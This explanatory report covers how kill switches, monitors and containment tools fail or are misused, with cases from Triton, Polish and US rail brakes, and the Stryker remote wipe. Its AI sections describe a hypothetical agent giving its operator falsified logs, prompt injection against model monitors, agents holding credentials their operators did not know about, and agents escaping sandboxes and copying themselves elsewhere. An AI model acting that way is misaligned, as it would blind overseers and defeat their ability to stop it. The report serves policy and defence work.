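# Attacks on and misuse of shutdown switches, monitors and containment tools

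## What safety controls do and how they can be turned against their users

A safety control is any mechanism meant to stop, watch, confine or disable a system in order to limit harm. Refineries have valves that close when pressure gets too high, companies have software that erases stolen laptops, and AI developers have programs that monitor their models and can halt them. All of these need privileged access, meaning permissions that ordinary users and programs lack. Software that inspects every file must be able to open every file, and software that erases stolen laptops must be able to erase them at any time. Anyone who gains this access can do the same things, including erase a laptop that was never stolen.

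The concern predates today's AI. In its guidance on control systems for chemical plants, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warns that remote diagnostic links can be dangerous. Such a link lets a specialist find faults from afar, but it can also start equipment unexpectedly or change the settings of the plant's safety functions. HSE expects operators to justify having the link at all, and to consider whether it should only read data or also send commands.

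### The main kinds of control

A kill switch stops a system or cuts off access to it, on site or remotely. Examples include the red button beside an escalator and a bank's power to block a lost card. A monitor is a person, program or model that watches a system and can raise an alarm or block an action, as a lifeguard does at a pool. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to limit the reach of a program or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself). Web browsers run pages in sandboxes so that a malicious site cannot read the files on a visitor's disk.

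Two other kinds of control, hooks and management systems, are less familiar, though most office workers depend on both. A hook is a point at which a program runs extra code, often to check or log an action before it happens. When someone opens a downloaded file, antivirus software uses a hook to scan it first. A management system is the central software that administrators use to configure, update, lock or wipe many devices. An employer might use one to erase a lost work phone.

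Every control also adds to the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can try to enter or influence a system. An antivirus scanner, for instance, has to read malicious files to detect them.

### False trips and failures on demand

Emergency shutdown systems are standard equipment in refineries and chemical plants, and the engineers who design them have worked out in some detail how they fail. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides such a system into three parts. Sensors measure a condition such as the pressure in a tank. A logic unit compares the reading with a limit. Final elements, such as valves or circuit breakers, carry out the shutdown.

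A shutdown system can fail in two basic ways. A false trip is an unneeded shutdown, caused by a fault or by malice. A failure on demand is a needed shutdown that does not happen. The international standard that Lundteigen describes has four grades for the probability of a failure on demand. The loosest allows a failure in between one in ten and one in 100 emergencies, and the strictest allows one in between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

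*Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) gives the probability that the whole chain fails as the sum of the probabilities for sensors, logic and final elements. An attacker who wants to disable a shutdown therefore needs only one weak part. When a person has to press the button, that person is often the weak part. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will typically fail to take the correct action one time in ten, and it never assumes a failure rate below one in a hundred.

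Designers cannot simply reduce both errors, because a backup that makes a system less likely to fail in an emergency can also make false trips more common. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a pipeline with two safety valves, one after the other. Either valve can stop the flow, so the pair fails in an emergency only if both stick. But either valve can also close by mistake, so the second valve adds false trips. If each valve sticks in one emergency out of 100 and closes by mistake once every ten years, and their faults are independent, the pair will fail in only one emergency out of 10,000 but will stop the flow by mistake once every five years.

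Requiring two devices to agree before triggering a stop has the opposite effect. False trips become very rare, because both devices must go wrong at about the same time, but the system now fails if either device does, which happens in nearly one emergency in fifty on the same figures. The usual compromise is to use three devices, any two of which can trigger the stop. This requires more equipment, but it produces fewer false trips and misses fewer emergencies than a single device, provided the devices fail independently. Ye's formulas include a term for faults with a common cause, and once two or more devices must agree, that term accounts for most of the remaining false trips. An attacker who can reach all three devices through the same network is a common cause, so the probability that they fail together can no longer be calculated by multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

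Frequent false trips can also make a missed shutdown more likely. Ye notes that they erode operators' trust, and that operators may then bypass the system, sometimes permanently. Someone who wanted a shutdown to fail could, in principle, trigger false trips repeatedly until the staff disabled the system.

A false trip can also cause harm. Lundteigen points out that the safe state depends on the system: an oil platform should shut down, an aircraft should keep flying to an airport, and a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water running. An airbag that inflates on the motorway can make the driver lose control.

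AI developers face the same choice. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) considers AI safety modules that vote on whether a situation is hazardous. If three of five must agree, there are fewer false alarms, but the group may miss a danger that only one specialised module can detect. If one alarm is enough, a single faulty module can halt everything. OpenAI has leaned towards stopping. When an automated monitor alerts its responders to an agent that looks dangerous, they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Some of these pauses will presumably be needless.

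### Stop commands and keep-alive signals

A stop command is a message that halts a system that would otherwise keep running. A keep-alive signal is a recurring permission without which the system stops. If the connection fails, a machine that waits for a stop command keeps running, while one that needs a keep-alive signal shuts down.

Where stopping is safe, industrial engineers generally prefer controls that trip when they lose signal or power. HSE recommends valves and switches that work this way, and Lundteigen describes a shutdown valve that a compressed spring closes as soon as the power fails. This design causes more false trips, because a power cut closes the valve even when nothing else is wrong. In *Energise to trip?*, a set of slides for engineers, Foord and Howard present the choice as one between safety and availability.

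Stop commands and keep-alive signals are open to different attacks. Someone who wants to keep a dangerous system running can defeat a stop command by blocking one message, but would have to forge a keep-alive signal repeatedly. Someone who wants to shut down a useful system only has to jam a keep-alive signal, but would have to forge or steal a stop command.

Several proposals would bring keep-alive signals to AI hardware. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that every data-center chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop without it (Hall, 2026, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, *Scientific American*). In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a chip that would also need authorisation to run, in the form of an "operating license", Axios reported.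 Whoever issues such permissions could stop every chip that depends on them by withholding them. An outage at the issuer, or an attack on it, could have the same effect.

### Four ways a safety control goes wrong

The simplest case is a control that someone or something triggers when there is no danger. A prankster who sets off a fire alarm by breaking the glass doesn't have to defeat any security to empty the building, because the alarm is designed to do that. The harm from a malicious false trip therefore roughly matches how much the control can affect, so a switch that can stop ten thousand machines is a more attractive target than one that can stop a single machine.

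An attacker can also cause a failure on demand by blocking a control, for example by cutting the line to a kill switch, or by blinding it, for example by feeding a monitor false readings. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical AI agent that gives the firm running it falsified logs, so that the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. When the monitor is a language model, an attacker can also use prompt injection, placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Staff who bypass a troublesome shutdown system also blind it, though without ill intent.

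In other cases the attacker doesn't care whether the control works and uses it only as a route into the system. HSE's diagnostic link is an example, because an attacker can use a connection installed for finding faults to alter the plant. Similarly, a flaw in an antivirus scanner can give the maker of a malicious file the scanner's permissions.

Finally, the rightful holder of a control can misuse it. The misuser can be an insider (a person who has, or recently had, legitimate access to a system), a supplier that disables a customer's product to win a dispute, or a government that orders a shutdown for reasons unrelated to safety. Passwords do little to prevent this because the person has the right password. One partial solution is shared control, which requires at least k of n keyholders to agree before a control acts, but it has the same trade-off as the valves.

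These categories overlap. Someone who steals an administrator's password and orders a management system to wipe every laptop has used the control as a way in and then triggered it wrongfully. "Capture" means taking over a safety control or diverting it to a purpose it was not built for, whether by an outsider or by its owner.

### Where an AI system can be stopped, and by whom

An AI model runs on chips in a data center, and its users reach it over a network through accounts. Each of these offers a place to intervene. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the options into levels. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", the party with the technical means to carry out a shutdown, which may be neither the AI system's developer nor its owner. Each level also has narrow and broad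 interventions, and the broader ones affect more bystanders. A network operator can block one address or cut off many, and an infrastructure operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data center.

Colgan and colleagues name who could act at most of these levels in the United States and why those actions might fail. For chips, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches and limits on connections between chips among the possible controls at data centers. Commercial products already exist at the account level. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

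| Level | Example of a stop | Who could carry it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Revoking an agent's credentials | Developer, cloud provider, or the business running the agent | The agent holds credentials no human knows about |
| Model access | Shutting down the model itself | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| Hosting | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
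| Network | Cutting the facility's connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centers | One missed path is enough to stay connected |
| Chips | Disconnecting a chip or withholding its licence | Data center operator or, under the proposals, the licence issuer | Existing chip controls need hardening against circumvention |
| Power | Disconnecting the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or computers in another country |

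Some of these weaknesses have already appeared. Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents have acquired and used credentials and accounts that their operators did not know about. They also report that when data centers lost their grid connection in two recent events, on-site backup power kept them running.

Choosing a level requires information that may be scarce in an emergency. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, the person giving the order would need to know where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Stopping a criminal who is using a commercial model requires little more than blocking an address or an account, but stopping an agent that has escaped its sandbox without its operator noticing may require several broad measures at once.

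An order to cut off some users can lead a company to cut off all of them. On 12 June 2026 the US government told the AI developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to *The Anthropic episode* (2026), an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Why a local shutdown is easy and a global one is hard

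Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in September 2026 that a local cutoff was "probably technically trivial", since a company that controls the servers can cut their power or unplug the network cable. Doing the same globally would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Vermeer thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

The main difficulty is finding the system. The tools Vermeer would use to isolate it work only if defenders know where it is running, and Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single machine to switch off. Colgan and colleagues add that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a runaway copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have produced it. They think a shutdown is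 unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Vermeer has explored a more speculative remedy, "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system. These agents would need wide access to other people's computers, which would again raise the problem of privileged access.

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to the switch metaphor because so many interconnected technologies cannot be reduced to one switch. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, preferred the phrase "ecosystem of actions" for the steps that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system.

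The human obstacles may be harder to remove than the technical ones. A bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, but having a switch does not determine who will use it. Vermeer doubted that a company would use one, even where it is trivial to build, because a shutdown would hurt the company's operations and competitive position. Nitzberg observed that people would have to decide when to shut a system down, possibly before they had all the information. Kahana said that companies "have no prayer" without the right policies and must decide in advance how they will respond.

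## Emergency stops in industry: a petrochemical plant and the railways

In 2017 hackers installed malware on the emergency shutdown controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They were apparently working towards a failure on demand, in which the shutdown does not happen when it is needed. In 2023 unauthorised radio signals stopped about 20 trains in Poland. These were false trips, meaning stops when there is no hazard, and the signals used a stop command that the railway had left open to anyone with a suitable transmitter.

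### What a safety instrumented system does

A refinery has two sets of controls. The ordinary control system runs the process and keeps temperatures, pressures and flows at the levels operators want. A safety instrumented system acts only when a reading passes a dangerous limit, and then it stops the process. It might halt rotating machinery or cut off the inflow or heating of a gas, according to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos' early technical report on the Saudi attack. The safety controller can usually override the ordinary controls, which might otherwise keep heating a gas that is already too hot.

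The plant's safety controllers could trigger an emergency stop without anyone's approval. E&E News, an energy news service that investigated the attack in 2019, compares them to a household circuit breaker. The controllers were Triconex units made by the French company Schneider Electric. Each contains three processors that run the same logic and vote on the result. If one processor's result differs from that of the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service.

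A safety system may go for years without having to act, so staff can easily fail to notice that someone has disabled it.

### The attack on Petro Rabigh

E&E News and Hart Energy identify the plant as Petro Rabigh, a 3,000-acre refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea coast. US prosecutors refer only to a foreign refinery. The Saudi state oil company, Saudi Aramco, and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical launched Petro Rabigh as a joint venture.

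The first sign of trouble came on a Saturday in June 2017, when a Triconex controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, so the plant restarted. Analysts later called this a missed opportunity to catch the intruders. The mistake is understandable, because safety controllers sometimes trip by accident and engineers looking for a fault may not consider an attack.

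At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline. Engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators looked further and found unusual traffic between the company's office network and the workstations that ran the plant. They then found the malware, which researchers named Triton or Trisis. The attackers had compromised at least six safety controllers.

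E&E News reports that the plant stayed down for more than a week. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the Department of Energy say in *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* that the refinery was shut for "several days". Much of that time was presumably spent working out what the plant could still rely on. Julian Gutmanis, who led Saudi Aramco's investigation according to E&E News' sources, said the team considered the entire organisation compromised and could no longer trust its systems. The responders also worried that the intruders had left hidden programs that would activate once they lost their connection.

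### Why the plant shut down safely

The attackers probably shut the plant down by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage, a conclusion that FireEye, the American security firm that Petro Rabigh hired, reached with moderate confidence. FireEye found that the controllers tripped after application code failed a validation check between redundant processors, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly that the controllers detected to bugs in the malware. The controllers were designed to stop the process when they could not verify a program, and they did so.

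The plant was well designed, but it was also lucky. The check compared processors with one another, and processors all running the same altered program would agree, so a version of Triton without the bugs might have passed. Andy Kling, Schneider Electric's director of cybersecurity, said that without the shutdown the malware "could have sat on the system for years".

### How the attackers got in, and the key they did not need to turn

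The attackers first got into the company's office network through a poorly configured firewall, then moved to the network that ran the plant. They eventually reached an engineering workstation from which they could reprogram the safety controllers.

The last step should have been much harder, since a safety system is in theory isolated from the rest of the plant. Dragos notes that operators often connect the two because shared wiring saves money and managers want the data. Some safety systems have connections that their operators do not know about.

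The key switch on the front panel of each Triconex controller should still have stopped the attackers. The controller's program can be changed when the switch is in the "program" position, but not when it is in the "run" position. At Petro Rabigh the switches were in the program position while the plant was operating, and the attackers could overwrite only the controllers in that state. Turning the key to "run" at each cabinet would have blocked this form of the attack. Staff may plausibly have left the switches in the program position for convenience, since an engineer can then change a controller's settings without walking to it.

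The maker and its customer disagreed, at least implicitly, about how much blame each deserved. In December 2017 Kling said that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in the product and that the hackers got in because the user had not followed the security guidelines. Dragos also thought the product had no such vulnerability. This early assessment was right about the key, but Schneider Electric's own investigators later found that Triton had used a previously unknown flaw in the controller. According to the FBI, the company fixed the flaw in June 2018, but older versions were still in use in 2022 and open to a similar attack.

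The intruders remained active for a time after they were discovered. When security staff changed passwords and added a second login step, the intruders altered phone numbers in the company's contact lists to capture the login codes. After the August shutdown, they got back into a file server and collected information on how the plant had responded, the FBI says.

### What might have happened

Disabling a safety system leads to an accident only if something also goes wrong in the process. Suppose a plant reaches a dangerous condition once every ten years and its safety system fails to act in one such case out of 1,000. The plant should then have an accident about once every 10,000 years, or once every ten years if the safety system is disabled. An attacker who also controls the process doesn't have to wait for a dangerous condition to arise, and investigators at Petro Rabigh believed the hackers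 had breached the ordinary control system too.

Gutmanis described a worst case in which toxic hydrogen sulfide gas escaped from the plant and high pressures and temperatures caused explosions. E&E News compares this with the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. The FBI says Triton gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, which would have let them cause major damage and deaths if the plant entered an unsafe state.

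Dragos was more cautious and thought that an attack on a safety system would most likely end in a shutdown, which requires far less knowledge than causing damage. Even an unexplained change to the settings could stop a plant, because operators would no longer know whether to trust the system. To cause an explosion, an attacker would have to find a point in the process where removing the automatic stop leads to disaster and no mechanical safeguard prevents it. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn this through network espionage alone.

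Dragos had not received the files containing the attackers' replacement logic, so it could not determine what the altered controllers would have done in an emergency. In 2019 E&E News reported that the attackers' ultimate goal was still unknown. There is strong evidence that they could disable the safety system, but weaker evidence that they had a finished plan to blow up the plant.

### Sanctions, charges and repairs

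Investigators first considered a malicious insider. They then considered Iran, because they found traces of a hacking group that analysts associate with the Iranian government. FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (October 2018) instead linked the intrusion, with high confidence, to a Russian government institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics in Moscow. Part of the evidence was that someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to read public reports about Triton. FireEye acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton.

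The US Treasury sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020, calling it "connected to the destructive Triton malware", according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*. The sanctions block any property the institute has under US jurisdiction and generally prohibit Americans from doing business with it, as the law firm Orrick's *OFAC sanctions Russian government research institution connected to malware* (2020) explains. The Treasury imposed them under a section of the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act that covers activities undermining cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government.

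In June 2021 a grand jury in Washington indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, and the US government unsealed the indictment on 24 March 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the indictment alleges that Gladkikh and unnamed co-conspirators designed Triton to make the safety system operate unsafely while it appeared to be working normally. When Gladkikh deployed it, the malware instead caused a fault that led to two emergency shutdowns.

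The indictment also alleges that in 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to hack the company that owned them. Gladkikh is charged with one count each of conspiring to damage an energy facility and attempting to do so, which carry up to 20 years in prison each, and one count of conspiring to commit computer fraud, which carries up to five. These are allegations, and defendants are presumed innocent. The State Department offered a reward of up to $10 million for information.

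Much of the advice to other plants concerns physical protection. The FBI recommends that operators put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, audit the keys regularly, and use gateways that let data out of the safety system but not in. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) told operators to remove and secure the key, and to display an alarm whenever the switch is in the program position. With an isolated network, engineers have to go to the safety workstation in person to change the safety logic. Dragos points out that such changes should be much rarer than updates to the ordinary controls, so the inconvenience is limited.

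### Radio stops in Poland

The people who stopped the Polish trains in August 2023 broadcast stop commands over a publicly known, unencrypted radio frequency, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. They did not need malware or access to a protected network. The trains' equipment was working, but it had no way to check who had sent a command, so it could not distinguish a railway worker who had seen an obstacle from a stranger with a transmitter.

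The attack was far simpler than Triton and easier to repeat. Triton worked only on one controller model running particular software versions, and Dragos thought adapting it to another plant would take significant work. A stop command that works on every train needs no such adaptation. Its effects are normally milder, since a stationary train is usually safe, although it can block a line and delay the trains behind it.

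### The radio link at the end of American trains

American freight trains have a related weakness, although no one is known to have exploited it. The last car carries an end-of-train device, which replaced the crewed caboose. Stephens (2025), in *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability*, explains that the device measures the pressure in the brake line and radios it to a unit in the locomotive about every 40 seconds, and immediately if the train's status changes. The locomotive can also send the device a radio command to apply the brakes at the rear, so that a long train starts braking from both ends.

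The device cannot reliably confirm that such an order came from its own locomotive. The messages include a check for transmission errors, but this does not prove who sent them. An attacker with suitable radio equipment could therefore send brake commands that stop a train suddenly, or could cause its brakes to fail. CISA published an advisory on this weakness (CVE-2025-1727) on 10 July 2025 and later revised it as *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025). The advisory covers every version of the protocol and lists affected devices from Wabtec, Siemens and DPS Electronics. CISA rated the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 7.2 on a newer one.

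Neil Smith, one of the two researchers whom CISA credits with reporting the flaw, said that someone with less than $500 worth of equipment could control a train's brakes from far away, cause a derailment or "shut down the entire national railway system". But Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment. He thought widespread attacks were especially unlikely unless the attacker had a large presence across the country.

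Stopping a single train looks feasible on either account, and CISA's advisory rates the complexity of an attack as low. Stopping the national network would be much harder, because a transmitter affects only the trains within its range. The danger of brake failure is harder to judge, since the researchers never managed to arrange a test on a working railway.

### Twenty years of warnings

Smith says he recently learned that someone had reported the weakness to the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the trade group that sets the industry's technical standards, as early as 2005. He found it independently in 2012, while doing research with a predecessor of CISA. The AAR called the problem "theoretical", according to TechRadar, and Smith says it wanted proof from the real world instead of a laboratory. But TechRadar reports that the federal rail regulator had no dedicated test track and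 that the AAR denied access to operating sites, where such proof could have been gathered.

The dispute became public in January 2016, when the magazine *Boston Review* published an article based largely on conversations with Smith. The article argued that the industry had not opened its systems to enough independent review and that its engineers had not been transparent with regulators. Fortune (2016) reported that industry representatives disputed the article, and the AAR said it contained inaccuracies and mischaracterisations. In 2018 another researcher, Eric Reuter, found the same flaw and presented technical details at DEF CON, a hacking conference. According to Smith, the AAR again took no action.

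Smith submitted the findings again in 2024. TechRadar reports that the AAR's director of information security still played down the threat, arguing that the devices were nearing the end of their life and did not need urgent replacement. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also says that the industry largely ignored the warnings. Much of this history comes from Smith, who had a long quarrel with the AAR, but CISA's Butera confirmed the main point, saying that the rail sector had understood and monitored the vulnerability for more than a decade.

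The AAR had chosen a successor to the old link before the advisory came out. Ondas (2025), a wireless company that led the development of the new standard, announced the choice in April 2025 and promoted the standard as a way to improve safety and efficiency and to support longer trains. After CISA's warning, AAR spokeswoman Jessica Kahanek told Stephens that railroads were putting "concerted effort" into the next generation of devices, which could improve communication and "securely enhance reliability".

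Replacement is slow because the flaw is in a protocol that many manufacturers share. Siemens told customers that it planned no software fix and could offer no specific countermeasures for its own products. CISA's interim advice, such as putting control systems behind firewalls, does little to stop someone with a radio near the track.

About 25,000 locomotive units and 45,000 end-of-train devices need upgrading. In July 2025 SecurityWeek reported that work should begin in 2026, while RAILTARGET, a trade site, did not expect an authenticated protocol before 2027. If those forecasts held, the railroads had at best only begun replacing the equipment in late 2026, and most trains still depended on the old link.

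Replacing the devices gradually creates a further problem, because a new end-of-train device may have to work with an old locomotive unit. If the device accepts the old unit's commands, an attacker can still forge them, but if it rejects them, the crew cannot brake from the rear by radio. Railroads can avoid this by keeping old and new equipment apart, but that is difficult when the same locomotives pull many different trains.

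### Why stop signals are easy to send, and what authentication costs

An open stop signal makes sense if its designer worries more about accidents than sabotage. The signal has to work immediately, perhaps with old or damaged equipment, and sometimes between people who have never dealt with each other. If it fails, people may die, whereas an unnecessary stop usually causes only a delay. Forging a signal was also harder before cheap software-defined radios, which let a computer produce many kinds of radio signal.

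The receiver needs authentication, or proof of who sent a stop command, usually based on a secret key. It also needs a way to recognise an old message that someone has recorded and sent again, such as a counter that goes up with every command. Encryption alone would not solve the problem, because it hides the contents of a message, and the contents of a stop command are hardly secret.

A modern chip can authenticate a short message in a small fraction of a second, so delay is a less serious problem than the risk that a genuine command may fail the check. A locomotive might have the wrong key for the device at the other end of its train, or the two counters might no longer match. Setting up the keys also takes work each time a crew assembles a new train. A signal meant to stop every train in an area is even harder to protect, because every train, including those from other companies, must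 be able to verify it.

A simple calculation shows when this risk is worth taking. Let *N* be the number of real emergencies in a year, *p* the share of genuine stop commands that the check wrongly rejects, and *H* the harm from a missed stop. Let *M* be the number of malicious stops that authentication prevents each year, and *h* the harm from each one. Leaving aside the cost of the equipment, authentication reduces total harm if

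*M* × *h* > *p* × *N* × *H*.

Suppose that there are 100 real emergencies a year, that an authentication check rejects one genuine stop command in 1,000, and that a missed stop is 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary one. Authentication would then have to prevent more than 100 malicious stops a year to do more good than harm. If it rejected only one genuine command in 100,000, it would have to prevent more than one malicious stop a year. These figures are invented, but they show why a railway with no record of malicious stops might reasonably have left its stop signal unauthenticated, and why reliable handling of keys matters so much.

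The calculation can change quickly, because a railway may go for decades without a malicious stop and then suffer many once people learn how easy they are to cause. A forged command may also do much more harm than delaying a train. If CISA is right that an attacker could use the American link to make brakes fail, a single forged message could do as much harm as a missed stop.

A train may need to stop within seconds, but an engineer rarely needs to reprogram a refinery's safety controller that fast. Requiring someone to turn a physical key before reprogramming therefore does little harm in an emergency, and it does not slow down the automatic shutdown. Petro Rabigh had this protection but was not using it.

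Manufacturers have worried about locking engineers out. Dragos reported in 2017 that the software projects on safety controllers typically contained two built-in accounts that customers could not control. The accounts were meant to guarantee administrators access in an emergency, but a moderately skilled outsider could also find and use them. Schneider Electric removed the accounts from its newer controllers and added mutual authentication, which requires each side of a connection to prove its identity. Plants with the newer controllers must ensure that someone with valid credentials is available in an emergency.

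## The remote wiping of Stryker's computers in 2026

On 11 March 2026 hackers erased tens of thousands of computers and phones belonging to Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, and to its staff. They used the company's own management system and a command meant for lost or stolen devices. Stryker could not make products for almost three weeks, and some patients had to wait for their operations.

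### Why companies can erase devices remotely

A lost laptop may hold customer records, contracts and saved passwords that are worth far more than the machine. Remote wipe lets an employer delete this data without having the laptop. An administrator selects the device in the management system and sends a command, and the device resets itself the next time it is online. Administrators also wipe devices when staff leave. The software vendor AdminDroid warns in *How to prevent accidental device wipes in Microsoft Intune* that they occasionally pick the wrong one.

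Stryker used Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that administrators operate through a web page. Once a device is enrolled in the service, administrators can install programs on it, run scripts, change its security settings or wipe it, wherever it is. Microsoft warns that a single compromised administrator account can affect a customer's entire environment. Employees sometimes enrol their own phones, usually to read work email, and may not realise that this can let their employer erase their photos.

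### What happened on 11 March

An unnamed source told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers took over an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, a role with broad powers over a company's Microsoft services (Paganini, 2026, *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*). The attackers had not broken into Microsoft Intune itself, and researchers thought they had probably stolen a password or found a way to raise the privileges of a lesser account (McCann, 2026, *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*).

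The attackers wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC, the source said, an average of more than seven a second. It was the middle of the night at Stryker's headquarters in Michigan and early morning in Ireland, its largest base outside the United States.

Stryker sent more than 5,000 Irish workers home that day, according to news reports cited by KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Some login pages showed the logo of a group called Handala. Staff kept in touch over WhatsApp, and callers to the media line in Michigan heard a recorded message about a "building emergency". One employee told the *Irish Examiner* that "anyone with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had their devices wiped".

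Stryker told staff to remove Intune and other work software from their own phones, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026). A phone that is no longer enrolled in Intune cannot receive a wipe command from it. The advice came too late for some employees, who lost personal data.

Stryker later said that it had acted quickly to "regain access" and remove the intruders, which suggests that the intruders had locked the company out of some of its own systems. A lockout would also slow repairs, since a company would normally use its management system to set up thousands of blank laptops.

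### Ordering, factories and hospitals

Stryker's medical products kept working. The company explained in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that its defibrillators, surgical robots and hospital communication systems ran separately from the Microsoft environment the attackers had reached. But the attack disrupted order processing, manufacturing and shipping. Sales representatives had to take orders by hand, and some sites went back to pen and paper.

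On the first day, a worker at a large US university medical system told KrebsOnSecurity that the system could not order the surgical supplies it normally bought from Stryker. The American Hospital Association knew of no direct disruption to hospitals at that point. By 19 March, Stryker had acknowledged that some operations needing implants made for a particular patient had been rescheduled because of shipping delays. Many other orthopaedic operations went ahead because hospitals already had Stryker's implants in stock.

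In the most serious reports, federal prosecutors said the attack had in some cases interfered with emergency care in Maryland, according to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence*. Some hospitals suspended their connections to Stryker for fear that the attack would spread, and clinicians had to rely on radio consultations and verbal descriptions. Several hospitals disconnected from LIFENET, a Stryker service that paramedics use to send a patient's heart tracing to the emergency department before the ambulance arrives.

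Stryker said that LIFENET worked normally throughout. If so, the hospitals cut off a sound and useful service, a kind of false trip. The precaution was still reasonable, because on the first day hospitals had little evidence beyond the word of a company that was still investigating.

### How many devices, and whether the attackers stole data

Handala claimed to have erased more than 200,000 servers, phones and other systems and to have shut offices in 79 countries. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors on 30 April that the attackers had wiped 40,000 laptops, as well as people's phones, according to Stryker's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He has given no figure for phones or other systems.

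The figure of nearly 80,000 devices from BleepingComputer's source fits that statement better than Handala's 200,000. Stryker has about 56,000 employees, so 80,000 devices would be about 1.4 per employee, enough for most to have a laptop and many to have an enrolled phone. Handala's figure would mean more than 3.5 per employee. Its list of countries also looks inflated, since Stryker's website mentioned employees in only 61. The Record and Mishcon de Reya still repeated the 200,000 figure as fact.

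Handala also claimed to have taken 50 terabytes of data before the wipe. Stryker said early on that investigators had found no indication of theft, McCann reported. The Record later wrote that the group had posted stolen company information on one of its websites. The attackers therefore probably took some data, but no public evidence supports the 50-terabyte figure.

### The attribution to Iran

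Handala presents itself as a group of pro-Palestinian activists. It described the attack as retaliation for a missile strike that hit an Iranian school on 28 February, at the start of the war between the United States and Iran, and killed at least 175 people. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks considers Handala one of several online personas of a hacking group affiliated with Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security.

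The US government agrees. On 19 March the Justice Department announced that it had seized four web domains, and said the ministry had used one of them to claim credit for an attack on an American medical technology company. Neither the announcement nor the redacted FBI affidavit named the company, but Cybersecurity Dive found that the details matched the attack on Stryker. Handala's website was back the next day, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026).

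Stryker itself referred only to "purported threat actors". Much of the evidence that the Justice Department described publicly concerns the websites, such as the Iranian internet addresses they had in common, and whoever ran a website claiming the attack did not necessarily carry it out. The logo on Stryker's login pages is better evidence that Handala was involved, because whoever put it there needed high-level access. The case for Iranian responsibility is strong, but less of the evidence is public than for Triton, where prosecutors charged a named person.

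### Why antivirus software had little to detect

Destructive attacks usually rely on a wiper, a malicious program that overwrites the data on each machine. Antivirus software can look for the program or the unusual behaviour it causes. At Stryker, each device received a valid instruction from the service that managed it and ran its own reset function. Nothing on the device distinguished this from an administrator erasing a stolen laptop. Security specialists call this use of tools already in place "living off the land".

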